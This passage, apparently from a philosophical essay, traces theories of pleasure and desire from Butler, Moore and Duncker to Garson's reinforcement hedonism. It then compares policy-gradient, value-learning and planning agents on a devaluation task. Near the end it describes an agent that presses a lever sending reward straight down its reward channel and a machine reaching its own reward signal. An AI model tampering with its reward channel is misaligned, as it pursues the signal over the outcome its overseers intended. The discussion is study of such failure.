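Alternatively, these people may still have wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned on the spot, so someone full of M&Ms might reasonably collect more for later. Others may have stopped eating early out of politeness, or pressed because they were bored. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this by replacing the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for money. After one or three days of training, participants saw a message announcing a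 crisis in which one of the two would now cost them money. The 107 people analyzed showed no sign of becoming less flexible with more training. A statistical procedure sorted 71 of them into a group that clearly adjusted, made up of 31 of the 55 people trained for one day and 40 of the 52 trained for three.

It is hard to see how one day of training could already have made people habitual when so many of them stopped as soon as pressing became costly, and when more practice went with more flexibility. People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward higher (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much appeal a snack had lost and how much people cut back. So some of the apparent habits were probably ordinary attempts to get a snack that people still wanted.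 But these correlations are modest and leave most of the variation between people unexplained. A warning about losing money may also prompt people to stop and think, which would hide any habit they had.

### Whether there are two systems

Studies of rats with brain damage give the clearest support for separate systems, because damage in one place disrupts goal-directed action and damage in another disrupts habit. Brain scans of people also support this. De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which people were better at withholding responses for devalued rewards if they had stronger connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, and worse if they had stronger connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex.

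Habit and goal-directed control are harder to separate in people's behaviour, because the devaluation test measures both on a single scale. Someone who keeps responding after devaluation may have a strong habit, or an ordinary habit that they control poorly. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, tend to keep responding, and some researchers took this to mean that they form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues think the patients more likely have trouble using what they know about the outcome.

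Time pressure can get round this problem. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had to respond almost immediately gave the old, practised response, although the same people responded correctly when they had a little longer. This suggests that people still have the practised response but usually override it. It also explains why ordinary devaluation tests, which give people plenty of time, so rarely find a habit. But a response that appears only when people have no time to think is weaker than the habit of Adams's rats, which had all the time they needed.

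Moviegoers eating stale popcorn may be the closest human parallel to those rats. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate it in a cinema even when it was stale, but their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. Being in the cinema seems to have triggered the eating, much as eight o'clock might prompt the woman to go to a bakery she no longer likes. However, the moviegoers already had their habits before the study, so the experimenters could not tell whether years of repetition had produced them.

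## Pleasure as the object of a desire and pleasure as its cause

Devaluation experiments can show that a rat presses a lever to get food, but not whether it wants the food or the pleasure of eating it. Philosophers have had the same difficulty with people. The clergyman Joseph Butler argued in his sermons of 1726 that people could not want only pleasure, because they would then have nothing to enjoy.

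Butler thought that we enjoy eating food, and would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. On his view, pleasure comes from getting something that suits a desire we already have, so the desire must come first, and it must be a desire for something other than pleasure. He called the general desire for one's own happiness self-love. Someone who had only self-love could not satisfy it, since happiness consists in satisfying other desires.

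Butler also answered an argument for egoism that people still use, which is that a man always acts from his own desires and any satisfaction he gets is his own. Butler agreed, but pointed out that this is equally true of a man who ruins himself for revenge or for a friend. If we call all such action self-love, we need a new name for coolly working out what will benefit us most.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case. Sidgwick experienced many pleasures, especially those of sight, hearing and smell, without having wanted anything beforehand. Someone who walks past a lime tree in flower may enjoy the scent without having had any appetite for it. So Butler's argument can't rule out the possibility that our earliest desires were all for pleasures of this kind.

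Sidgwick still agreed with Butler's conclusion, because he thought he could observe it in himself. Hunger seemed to him an impulse to eat. The desire for the pleasure of eating often accompanies hunger, but it leads people to do different things. A glutton who wants that pleasure may deliberately make himself hungrier, or eat slowly to make the meal last. If hunger were just the desire for pleasure, it would be hard to explain how he could restrain his hunger for the sake of that pleasure.

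A hedonist can accept all this about hunger and still say that it is not an ultimate desire, because we want food, esteem or knowledge only because we think they will bring us pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the hedonist's most promising reply to Butler, but adds that being able to tell such a story about a desire is no reason to believe the story.

### Moore's glass of port

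Moore thought that hedonists had confused two ways in which a pleasure can explain a desire. Suppose a man wants a glass of port. On Moore's own theory, the idea of drinking it gives him pleasure now, and this pleasure helps to produce the desire. On the hedonist's theory, he wants the pleasure that he expects to get from the port. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, Moore said that hedonists confused "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". The man can say that he wants the port "because of the pleasure" on either theory.

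Moore was willing to admit that some present pleasure is among the causes of every desire, although he said he could not vouch for this. He denied that this helped the hedonist. In his example, a man who wants a glass of port already has the pleasure of thinking about it before he wants it, so that pleasure can't be what he wants. The admission also doesn't support Mill's proof, which required pleasure to be what people desire.

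Moore argued that we don't want only pleasure, because a man who did might be led to drink wormwood instead of port. This argument is weak, since a hedonist would say the man chooses port because he believes it will give him pleasure and wormwood will not. Moore's better argument is that we often pursue a thing without being conscious of expecting pleasure from it. Gay could reply that we have merely stopped thinking about the pleasure. But the hedonist then has to show that the expectation still motivates us, since Gay's own misers seem to have lost it.

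### Whether only a present pleasure can move us

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, proposed a general law of motivation in *Fragen der Ethik* (1930). Under this law, when several ideas could move a person to act, she acts on the idea she finds most pleasant, or least unpleasant, at the time. *A reconstruction of Schlick's psycho-sociological ethics* (Leinfellner, 1985) describes Schlick's ethics as an empirical discipline based on psychology and sociology, in which pleasure and displeasure govern ethical behaviour.

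Schlick's law is consistent with a soldier staying with wounded comrades under fire. He may expect no pleasure from staying, but find the thought of leaving them worse than the thought of being killed. But the law may fit every case equally well. Sidgwick noticed that when we say a man does "as he pleases", we usually mean only that he chooses. If the "most pleasant" idea just means the one the person acts on, Schlick's law can't be false. To test it, we would have to find out how pleasant each idea was before the person decided.

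If Schlick is right, hedonism of the future may seem to be just a form of hedonism of the present. Troland had said that a pleasure that hasn't happened yet can't cause anything. When the woman sets out for the bakery because she expects to enjoy the bread, she is moved by an expectation she has this morning. If that expectation moves her by being pleasant, present pleasure seems enough to explain why she goes.

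This argument confuses the cause of a desire with what the desire is about. Suppose a man reads a letter today about a court hearing in March and books a train. The letter caused his plans, but the plans are about the hearing. Likewise, a thought that moves the woman this morning can be about a pleasure she will have in ten minutes. According to hedonism of the future, the thoughts that ultimately move us are about our own pleasure. According to Schlick's law, those thoughts are pleasant, or at least less unpleasant than the alternatives, but could be about anything.

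Garson points out that a man may enjoy imagining his revenge while knowing that he probably wouldn't enjoy taking it. The pleasant thought moves him, but it isn't the thought of a future pleasure. A gourmet, by contrast, may refuse a cake at four o'clock because he knows he will enjoy his dinner more if he is hungry. A follower of Schlick can say that the thought of the better dinner must be more pleasant than the thought of the cake. Even if that is true, the gourmet is acting to get a pleasure he expects, so hedonism of the future is also true of him.

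### Strawberries and good causes

Duncker doubted that the pleasantness of a desired thing, as we imagine it beforehand, is an actual pleasure. He once asked a friend whether the image of a plateful of strawberries was pleasant to him, and the friend said it gave him actual pleasure. When Duncker asked whether he would rather have this image or real strawberries, the friend chose the real ones, and said he would do so however poor they were, as long as they were at all pleasant. Duncker concluded that the pleasantness of the image could not be a weaker version of the pleasure of eating, because no amount of it would equal even a little of that pleasure.

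If Duncker was right, Moore and Schlick were wrong to suppose that an actual pleasure accompanies every desire. But his experiment assumes that his friend was choosing whichever gave him more pleasure. If the friend simply wanted strawberries, he would have turned down the image however much he was enjoying it. Duncker's other example is an explorer dying of thirst in a desert. The thought of water torments him, although he has never wanted anything more. This is better evidence against Moore, who thought the idea of a drink caused a pleasure that helped to produce the desire. Schlick could still say that the explorer finds the thought of going without water even worse.

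Duncker thought the dispute over hedonism had lasted so long partly because each side had different cases in mind. Hedonists tended to think of food, drink and art, while their opponents thought of devotion to causes and children. He had heard that McDougall, a leading opponent of hedonism, didn't much appreciate sensory or artistic pleasures but was a very good golfer, and he thought this explained a good deal about McDougall's position.

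Duncker distinguished the wine a person wants from the drinking of it and the experience of its flavour. The wine is a means to the experience, and the pleasure is a quality of that experience. Duncker described the flavour as "aglow with pleasantness". We can't separate the pleasure from the flavour as we can separate gold from rock. So even in this case, the hedonist's favourite, it would be misleading to say that the drinker wants pleasure and doesn't care about the taste.

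Someone who wants a good cause to win, by contrast, will be happy to learn that it has won, but she isn't fighting in order to have that happy experience. Duncker challenged the hedonist to explain why we readily admit that wine is only a means to an experience but deny this of the victory. He thought nobody had seriously tried. An obvious explanation is that people would be embarrassed to admit that they supported a cause for the good feeling. This may be true of some of them, but it needs evidence, and it doesn't account for people who would give up their own chance of seeing the victory to make it more likely.

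Duncker's best evidence for a difference was what happens when people deliberately seek the enjoyment. A gourmet can build up an appetite in order to enjoy satisfying it, without spoiling his dinner. Duncker thought that we can't similarly work up a love for someone in order to enjoy her happiness, because watching for our own enjoyment would damage the love. Sidgwick was less strict. He described a man who finds life dull and takes up some useful work to have an occupation. The work bores him at first, but he comes to care about the result, as he had foreseen, and then he enjoys the work. His desire to be less bored has led him to desire something else. Sidgwick thought that we can fully enjoy many pleasures of pursuit only when we are not aiming at them.

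A person can have both kinds of desire in a single evening. Duncker's hedonist imagines a newcomer at a party who tries to join a group of old friends and fails. At first he wants to be part of the group. As the evening becomes more unpleasant, he wants to escape the unpleasantness, so he leaves or tries to stop caring whether they accept him. His wish to escape is about a feeling, but he has that feeling only because he wanted to join the group and couldn't.

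Duncker concluded that motives lie on a scale. A man with a toothache is at one end. He wants only to stop the pain and has no personal interest in the damaged tissue that causes it. Someone unhappily in love is at the other end. Her pain comes from loving another person, and that love is as much hers as the wish to stop hurting. This seems a fair description of human motives. It also means that one convincing example of someone who wants pleasure, or of someone who doesn't, will not settle what people want in general.

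### Inferential and reinforcement hedonism

The philosopher Justin Garson gave the distinction its fullest modern statement. He uses the term "inferential hedonism" for the view that all of a person's ultimate desires are about her own pleasure or pain. On this view, she wants anything else only because she believes that getting it will promote her pleasure. Usually she believes it will cause pleasure, but she may believe it is part of pleasure, much as Mill said virtue could be part of happiness. Garson chose the name because the person infers what else to want from her beliefs.

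Reinforcement hedonism is the view that a person's ultimate desires, whatever they are about, persist only because they are associated with pleasure. The person doesn't have to believe that this association exists. Suppose she wants her neighbour to recover from an illness, for the neighbour's sake. A reinforcement hedonist can accept that this is an ultimate desire, but will say that it would soon disappear if no pleasure ever went with it. Her instrumental desires don't depend on pleasure in this way, since they last as long as she believes that they serve her other desires.

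Inferential hedonism is hedonism of the future. Reinforcement hedonism is a hedonism of the past that applies to desires, whereas Thorndike's law of effect applied to responses. Garson compares the process to natural selection. A person has a stock of ultimate desires, some perhaps innate and some acquired, and pleasure keeps some of them going while others die out. (He admits that the comparison is imperfect, as desires don't reproduce.)

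A monk who wants sex all his life but never has it is a problem for the view that pleasure sustains desire, since he never gets the pleasure of having it. Garson replies that pleasure can come from satisfying a desire or from imagining that one has satisfied it. Each time the monk fantasizes about sex, the pleasure reinforces his desire. Garson explains a lifelong desire for world peace in the same way.

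This reply is plausible for some monks. But imagining something we can't have is often painful, as it was for Duncker's explorer, and a monk who thinks his desire is sinful may find his fantasies more painful than pleasant. Reinforcement hedonism seems to predict that his desire will fade, but it is not obvious that it does. Garson could say that the pleasure still outweighs the pain. We would then need a way to measure them that doesn't rely on the fact that the monk still wants sex.

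Garson's first argument for reinforcement hedonism is that it lets us agree with both Butler and Bentham. Butler was right that we usually want things other than pleasure, and that pleasure comes from getting them. Bentham was also right that pleasure and pain govern all our motives, however noble, because no ultimate desire lasts without their support.

The two views fit together, but not quite as neatly as Garson suggests. If Butler was right that pleasure comes from getting what we want, then every desire we satisfy will be rewarded, whatever it is for, and pleasure will have little effect on which desires survive. Pleasure can select among our desires only if some of the things we want disappoint us when we get them. Sidgwick's correction therefore helps Garson. If some things please us whether or not we wanted them, and others fail to please us even though we did, then pleasure can reinforce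 some desires more than others.

### Four objections

Garson accepts an evolutionary argument against inferential hedonism and considers whether it also refutes his own view. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that natural selection was more likely to produce parents who care about their children for the children's sake than parents who care only about their own pleasure. Both kinds of parent need beliefs and desires, so evolution could have produced either about as easily, and a desire about a child should use no more energy than a desire about oneself. But the hedonistic parent is less reliable, because she will look after a child only as long as she believes that doing so will bring her pleasure. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that this belief might be so fixed that no evidence could change it. Garson thinks this reduces the difference in reliability but doesn't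 eliminate it, because the hedonistic parent still depends on an extra belief that might fail to develop.

Garson replies that this argument doesn't carry over to reinforcement hedonism. Sober and Wilson could assume equal energy use because their two parents differed only in what they wanted. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals disagree about the mechanism that sustains desires, and nobody knows how much energy each mechanism would use. This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but the worry about reliability remains. A parent whose love depends on pleasure may lose that love during several months of broken sleep, so there would have been some selection pressure to protect parental love from this.

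A second objection is that a theory shouldn't be called hedonism if it allows people to care about others for their own sake. Garson answers that hedonists have always thought that pleasure is somehow behind all our motives. Both of his hedonisms imply that our concern for others depends on its real or supposed effect on our own pleasure and pain, and would vanish if that link were broken. In his view, this dependence justifies calling them hedonism. The name is harmless if we remember that a reinforcement hedonist can be a thorough altruist.

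Someone might also object that reinforcement hedonism is trivially true, because its defenders can use "pleasure" to mean whatever sustains desires. Garson admits that he has no precise definition of pleasure and leaves that to neuroscience. But he argues that the theory could be false, using an example from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who thinks that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-sensitive to the drug. An addict can then go on wanting the drug long after he has stopped enjoying it much. We can therefore at least conceive of something other than pleasure strengthening a desire.

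This answers the charge of triviality, but if Berridge's account is right and the addict's desire is an ultimate one, addiction may be an actual counterexample to reinforcement hedonism. Garson points out that nobody has completely separated wanting from expected enjoyment in a human being. However, reinforcement hedonism doesn't require that people expect to enjoy what they want. A desire that persists without pleasure to sustain it would refute the theory, even if the addict wrongly expects to enjoy his next dose.

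Garson considers the strongest objection to be that pleasure may be only one of several things that sustain ultimate desires. He has no argument that there are no others, and says that this is a question for experiment. He recommends reinforcement hedonism partly because it preserves what attracted people to traditional hedonism while avoiding its mistakes. That might appeal to a disappointed hedonist, but it isn't a reason to believe that only pleasure sustains ultimate desires. Dickinson's experiments suggest that tasting a food can change how much a rat wants it, but they don't come close to showing that a person's concern for justice would die out without pleasure.

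### Pleasure as a side effect

Garson writes in a footnote that his theory would be undermined if a single brain event both caused pleasure and strengthened desires, while the pleasure itself did nothing to strengthen them. Desires would then grow stronger whenever we felt pleasure, as reinforcement hedonism predicts, but not because of the pleasure. Some researchers think dopamine signals work roughly like this, but Garson considered the evidence inconclusive when he wrote.

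Troland's theory would fail this test because in it pleasure is a sign of reinforcement, not its cause, even though he called the theory a hedonism of the past. Pleasure doesn't do the strengthening in Thorndike's later theory of a confirming reaction either. So if Garson's common cause exists, much of what psychologists have said about reinforcement could still be true, but it would be wrong to call it hedonism.

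Garson also claims that the ambiguity in Bentham's remark about our two masters had "not yet been recognized". This may be true of that sentence, but Moore had clearly separated pleasure as the cause of a desire from pleasure as its object in 1903, and Troland had distinguished past from anticipated pleasure by 1930. A footnote in Duncker's 1941 paper groups Troland's theory with Thorndike's law and contrasts both with a direct effect of pleasure on striving. Garson says that a remark by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette prompted his own distinction. Garson added a theory specifically about ultimate desires. In Moore's account, a pleasant thought helps to cause a desire at the moment we have it, and in Thorndike's, satisfaction strengthens a response, but neither account explains why someone goes on caring about her neighbour for twenty years.

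### A desire that would fade without satisfaction

In "An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism" (1964), Michael Slote suggested that certain theories of learning, if true, would provide empirical support for a form of egoism. On these theories, we are born with a few selfish drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all our other motives because they have led to the satisfaction of those drives. An acquired motive never becomes independent in the way that Allport thought it could, so the desire to help others would eventually disappear if helping stopped leading to any selfish reward. This dependence can make it seem that we wanted the reward all along.

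LaFollette wrote in 1988 that people naturally do less of an activity, even a moral one, if they are "not ultimately satisfied by it". He considered psychological egoism false but thought this was the truth in it.

LaFollette was right to separate the two claims. A biologist who never slept would soon lose interest in beetles, but that doesn't mean she studies beetles in order to sleep. Similarly, a volunteer at a homeless shelter might quit after a year in which the work brought her no satisfaction, although satisfaction was never what she wanted from it. Sidgwick, following Hutcheson, thought a person might even cultivate kindness for its pleasures and, if she succeeded, would then want to help others for their own sake.

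Slote could reply that we can call people egoists if all their motives depend on selfish rewards. But egoists usually make a different claim, that people are always ultimately trying to benefit themselves. The two claims lead to different predictions. Suppose the volunteer learns on Monday that a new medicine will prevent her from getting any satisfaction from the shelter, now or later. If she was going only for the satisfaction, she has no reason to go on Tuesday, but if past satisfaction merely strengthened her desire to help, she should still want to go, at least until that desire fades.

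Her behaviour on Tuesday might not show whether she is a hedonist. A hedonist might still go to the shelter out of habit, or because of Stich's fixed belief, since she might be unable to stop believing that the work would please her, whatever her doctor said. Her response to realising that her desire to help will fade would be more revealing. If she cares about the people at the shelter, she has a reason to set up a monthly payment now, while she still wants to, so that they keep getting meals after she stops caring. Someone who wanted only the satisfaction of helping would have no reason to pay for meals that she knew would bring her no satisfaction.

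## Where reinforcement learning algorithms look back and where they look ahead

Nobody can directly observe what a volunteer at a homeless shelter ultimately wants. But an engineer who trains an artificial agent knows exactly how reward changes the agent and, at least for simple agents, how the agent chooses. She can therefore check whether reward affects a choice only through past training, or whether a prediction of future reward also helps determine it.

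Whether reinforcement learning looks back or ahead depends on the algorithm. Policy gradient methods make an action more probable if reward followed it. Value learning stores a prediction of the reward that each action will bring. Planning works out what each action would lead to and compares the results. Engineers often combine these methods.

Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A produces sucrose, which the training program scores as a reward of 1, and lever B produces pellets, which it scores as 0.4.

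### Strengthening what worked

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of policy gradient algorithms that he called REINFORCE. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give a rule that we can write as

Δθ = α(*G* − *b*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the connection weights of a neural network, and Δθ is the algorithm's change to them. The step size α controls how large the changes are. The agent took action *a* in situation *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The return *G* is the total reward that followed the action. The algorithm compares *G* with a baseline *b*, such as the average return so far.

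The remaining term, ∇log π(*a*|*s*), is a direction in which to change θ. It lists how fast the logarithm of the action's probability rises as each number in θ increases. A small step in this direction makes the agent more likely to take the same action in the same situation. The logarithm corrects for the agent trying more probable actions more often. Without it, those actions would gain from the extra updates even if they earned less reward.

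For a task with several steps, the return is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward that comes straight after the action, *r*₂ the next one, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a delivery robot takes three actions and earns 1 point only at the end, and γ is 0.9, its last action gets a return of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the first 0.81.

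Sutton and Barto say that the return includes "all future rewards" up to the end of the task, meaning future relative to the action. REINFORCE makes its updates "in retrospect", so all of those rewards have arrived by the time it uses *G*. If the robot turns left at nine o'clock and delivers the parcel at five past, the algorithm strengthens the left turn after five past. Similarly, Thorndike's cat clawed first, and the fish it then received strengthened the clawing. Unlike the cat's nervous system, the training program can keep a complete record of what the agent did, so it doesn't need a trace that fades within seconds.

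In the simplest policy for the two levers, θ contains only a preference for each lever, *h*(A) and *h*(B), and the probability of pressing A is

π(A) = exp *h*(A) / [exp *h*(A) + exp *h*(B)]

where exp *x* means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. This formula, called a softmax, turns any two preferences into probabilities that add up to 1. Both preferences start at 0, so the agent is equally likely to press either lever. Let α be 0.5 and *b* be 0. When the agent presses A and earns 1, the rule raises *h*(A) by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and lowers *h*(B) by the same amount. The probability of pressing A is now 0.62, and after a second rewarded press it is 0.71.

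Nothing in this policy predicts sucrose or reward. Sutton and Barto point out that a preference of this kind has "no interpretation in terms of reward", and that adding 1,000 to every preference would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. With enough training, the gap between the two preferences would grow without limit, although the reward for sucrose is never more than 1. Past reward explains why the probability is 0.71, but the next reward enters the calculation only after the press. This is hedonism of the past, with reward in place of pleasure.

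### Storing a prediction

A value learner keeps a number *Q*(*a*) for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that will follow. After every action it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* + γ*V*′ − *Q*(*a*)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. Here *r* is the reward just received, and *V*′ is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from its new situation, usually the highest *Q* available there. The difference in square brackets is the prediction error, and the learner changes its estimate by a fraction α of that error. It usually takes the action with the highest stored estimate, but occasionally tries another.

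In the lever example, nothing follows a press except its reward, so *V*′ is 0. If *Q*(A) starts at 0 and α is 0.5, successive rewarded presses raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and it approaches 1. *Q*(B) approaches 0.4.

Unlike the preferences, these numbers are predictions. If we added 1,000 to both, the learner would make the same choice at first, but its estimates would be badly wrong and further presses would bring them down. Sutton and Barto describe a trick that relies on this correction. An engineer starts every estimate far too high, so each action the learner tries yields less reward than predicted, and the learner switches to another until it has tried them all several times. They call such a learner "disappointed", in quotation marks.

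A value learner looks ahead in that it acts on a prediction of reward, but it predicts only an amount. If the engineer refills lever A's dispenser with chocolate that also scores 1, the prediction error is 0 and the learner's behavior doesn't change. Tinklepaugh's monkey searched the cup for its missing banana, so it had evidently expected more than an amount. The value learner is more like Kant's hedonist, who cares how much enjoyment there will be and not where it comes from.

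### Working out what will happen

A planner needs a model, which is anything it can use to predict the results of its actions. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o*|*a*) × *u*(*o*)

where *P*(*o*|*a*) is the probability that action *a* will lead to outcome *o*, *u*(*o*) is the value that the planner puts on that outcome, and Σ means that we add up the products for all the possible outcomes. If the planner's model says that A always leads to sucrose, worth 1, and B always leads to pellets, worth 0.4, it will press A.

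A planner therefore stores information about the levers separately from information about the foods. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) discusses a similar idea, that people may represent both the value they expect from their actions and the intrinsic reward of the outcomes.

Sutton and Barto show why the separation matters with an imaginary rat in a maze with two turns. Left then right leads to a reward of 4, left then left to nothing, right then left to 2, and right then right to 3. The rat learns to go left and then right. Then someone puts it directly into the box that had held 4, where it now finds only 1. A planning rat can combine this with what it knows about the maze, and on its next run it will turn right twice. A value learner has to walk through the maze to the box and find the small reward there. If the learning rate α is 0.5 and there is no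 discounting, it will go left three more times, because the change has to spread from its estimate for the second turn to its estimate for the first.

Few real tasks are small enough to plan to the end. A chess program may look some moves ahead and then use a stored value to evaluate the position it would reach. *Reward Function Design* notes that actor–critic systems, which learn a policy and a value function together, also generally evaluate complicated plans with the learned value function rather than the true reward function. The two can differ in unfamiliar situations. Gay's resting places carry the same risk, since they may no longer lead where they used to.

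### When the sucrose becomes worthless

Suppose sucrose now earns a reward of 0, much as it lost its appeal to rats that fell ill in devaluation experiments. The policy gradient agent has had its two rewarded presses, and the value learner has practiced enough for its estimates to be accurate. The planner has already learned, away from the levers, that sucrose now earns no reward.

| Agent | Before any unrewarded press of A | After one | After two |
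|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, *b* = 0 | Presses A with probability 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Policy gradient, *b* = 1 | Presses A with probability 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Value learner | *Q*(A) = 1, so presses A | *Q*(A) = 0.5, so presses A | *Q*(A) = 0.25, so presses B |
| Planner | Presses B | | |

With no baseline, an unrewarded press changes nothing, because the rule multiplies the change by the return, which is 0. Williams notes that some algorithms of this kind coincide with an older rule called reward-inaction. This resembles Thorndike's revised law, in which "Right" strengthened an answer and "Wrong" did almost nothing. The agent can still recover, but only by pressing the other lever, B. Each press of B earns 0.4 and makes B more likely, and after four presses the agent slightly prefers B.

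If we set the baseline to 1, the average of the agent's rewards so far, an unrewarded press makes A less likely, and so does a press that earns 0.4, because both fall below the average. This roughly matches the behavior of Crespi's rats, which ran more slowly for sixteen pellets after getting 256. A defender of the law of effect could therefore explain their slowing without supposing that rats look ahead, although the rats slowed within a few runs and a baseline rule may need many. The training program uses the average to update the policy, but the policy doesn't use it to choose a lever. Changing the baseline doesn't alter the average direction of the updates, as Sutton and Barto prove, and it affects only how much they vary.

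The value learner acts on a prediction of future reward, yet it presses A twice for something worthless, because nothing connects the value it has stored for the lever with anything it might learn about sucrose elsewhere. Only the planner changes its behaviour before its first unrewarded press, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. Sutton and Barto say that psychologists widely, though not universally, accept planning as the explanation for the rats' behaviour.

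The planner also depends on past experience. If it had not learned that sucrose was now worthless, it would keep pressing A, like the rats that had been ill once but had not yet tasted the sugar water again.

Sutton and Barto also describe a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) that animals both plan ahead and store values, and act on whichever they have more reason to trust. Planning does better early on, because a short-term prediction, such as which food a lever gives, takes little experience to learn. Stored values take more experience to learn, but they avoid the shortcuts and errors of a long chain of reasoning, so animals come to rely on them later. This would explain why extra practice gave Adams's rats a habit, though it has mostly failed to produce habits in people.

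### What the algorithm maximizes and what the agent is after

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update changes the policy in a direction that increases expected reward. Researchers therefore say that the algorithm maximizes expected reward and call expected reward the training objective. From there it is easy to say that reward is the agent's objective too, as Sutton and Barto do when they describe an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

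This is a misleading description of the policy with two preferences. If the engineer switches off the training program, that policy will keep pressing A 71 per cent of the time, whatever sucrose is worth. The training program doesn't represent the objective either. Williams stressed that his algorithms climb towards higher expected reward without estimating the slope, or even storing the information needed to estimate it. Expected reward appears in his theorem about the algorithms, but neither the policy nor the update rule contains a number for it.

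Sutton and Barto's description is easier to defend if we count the learning process as part of the agent. If the engineer leaves the training on and changes the rewards every month, the system as a whole will keep shifting towards the lever that gives more reward, so it makes some sense to say that it seeks reward. But a species also shifts towards whatever helps its members reproduce, and we don't conclude that each animal wants descendants. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, bases an argument about trained agents on this difference between what training selects for and what the trained policy wants.

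The two-lever policy is too simple to want anything. A large neural network trained by the same rule might contain a model of the world and use it to plan, and its plans might aim at delivering parcels, getting points or something else. The rule adjusts whichever numbers would have made the rewarded action more probable, which neither requires the network to plan nor prevents it from planning.

The difference between objective and aim also affects how we should read what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. This is the claim that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. Abel and colleagues want researchers to treat this hypothesis more cautiously. They cite a proof that a reward function can capture someone's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the person to rank every pair of outcomes, so the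 person can't hold that happiness and justice are incomparable. Other axioms rule out some common attitudes to risk.

These results show limits on what an engineer can specify with a reward function, but they don't show what, if anything, a system trained on it will want. Sutton and Barto mention a robot that earns a point for each empty can it collects. Even if that reward perfectly expresses the engineer's wishes, the trained robot might want cans, want points or have no wants.

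### The sucrose or the signal

A planner can aim at reward in more than one sense. The planner with the levers assigned values to outcomes, 1 to sucrose and 0.4 to pellets, and chose between the foods it predicted. Another planner might predict the reward signal, which is the number the training program will send it, and choose the action it predicts will bring the highest number. Both planners press A as long as sucrose is worth 1.

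Suppose the engineer adds a lever C, which produces no food but sends a 5 down the reward channel. The planner that aims at the signal presses C, but the planner that aims at food predicts an empty tray and ignores it, even if it understands the wiring perfectly. If the engineer then removed lever C and cut the reward channel, but left the food dispensers alone, the planner that aims at food would still press A, while the planner that aims at the signal would have no reason to press anything. The miser offered a false belief that his vault is full faces much the same choice as the planners do at lever C.

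A policy gradient agent or a value learner would also come to press C if it tried C once or twice while training was on. So a settled habit of pressing C doesn't show that an agent aims at the signal. It would be better evidence if an agent that had never received a reward from C found out how the wire worked and went straight to it.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning hides this difference. Sutton and Barto place both the reward signal and its computation outside the agent, because they say reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Under that assumption, a well-chosen signal always means what the engineer intended. But a real machine may be able to reach its own reward channel. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a variant in which the agent doesn't perceive the reward directly and can only estimate it through experiments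 that may be costly. Such an agent has to treat reward as a fact about the world that it might infer wrongly from its evidence.

### Rebuilding the miser

Value learning gives a precise version of the associationists' story about money. Suppose an agent can work for a coin and then buy bread with it, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The coin itself gives no reward. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all the estimates start at 0.

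The first time the agent spends a coin, its estimate for spending rises to 0.5. The next time it works for a coin, it gets no reward, but having a coin now has an estimated value of 0.5, so its estimate for working rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After many rounds, the estimates approach 1 for spending and 0.9 for working. The learning rule adds *r* and γ*V*′ together, so getting a valuable coin trains the agent in the same way as getting bread. Psychologists call something like the coin a conditioned reinforcer. A value learner takes Gay's shortcut from money to happiness further, because it stores nothing about bread.

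If the baker closes, the estimates fall again, first for spending and then for working. Sutton and Barto describe a simulation in which a signal came to predict food, and then a new signal was added before it and the food no longer followed. The new signal gained value for a while, then lost it as the old one stopped predicting food, a pattern also seen in animals.

This agent values money, but unlike Mill's miser, it spends it. When it has a coin, spending is worth 1 and keeping the coin until tomorrow is worth at most 0.9. Without discounting, the two would be worth the same. James Mill added up all the pleasures that money can buy, but if a coin can buy only one of bread, coal or a hat, a value learner gives the coin the value of the best one.

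To produce a miser, we have to make keeping the coin rewarding. Suppose the training program gives the agent a reward of 0.2 for each day it keeps the coin. With γ = 0.9, keeping it forever is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2, twice as much as bread, so the agent will never buy bread again. The coin used to have value as a means of getting bread, and we have now written some of that value into the reward function.

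### When a reward function contains means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out. They start from a reward function *r* that contains only what a person wants for its own sake, and a value function *V* that measures how much reward lies ahead of each situation. A second reward function conflates the two if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

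(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

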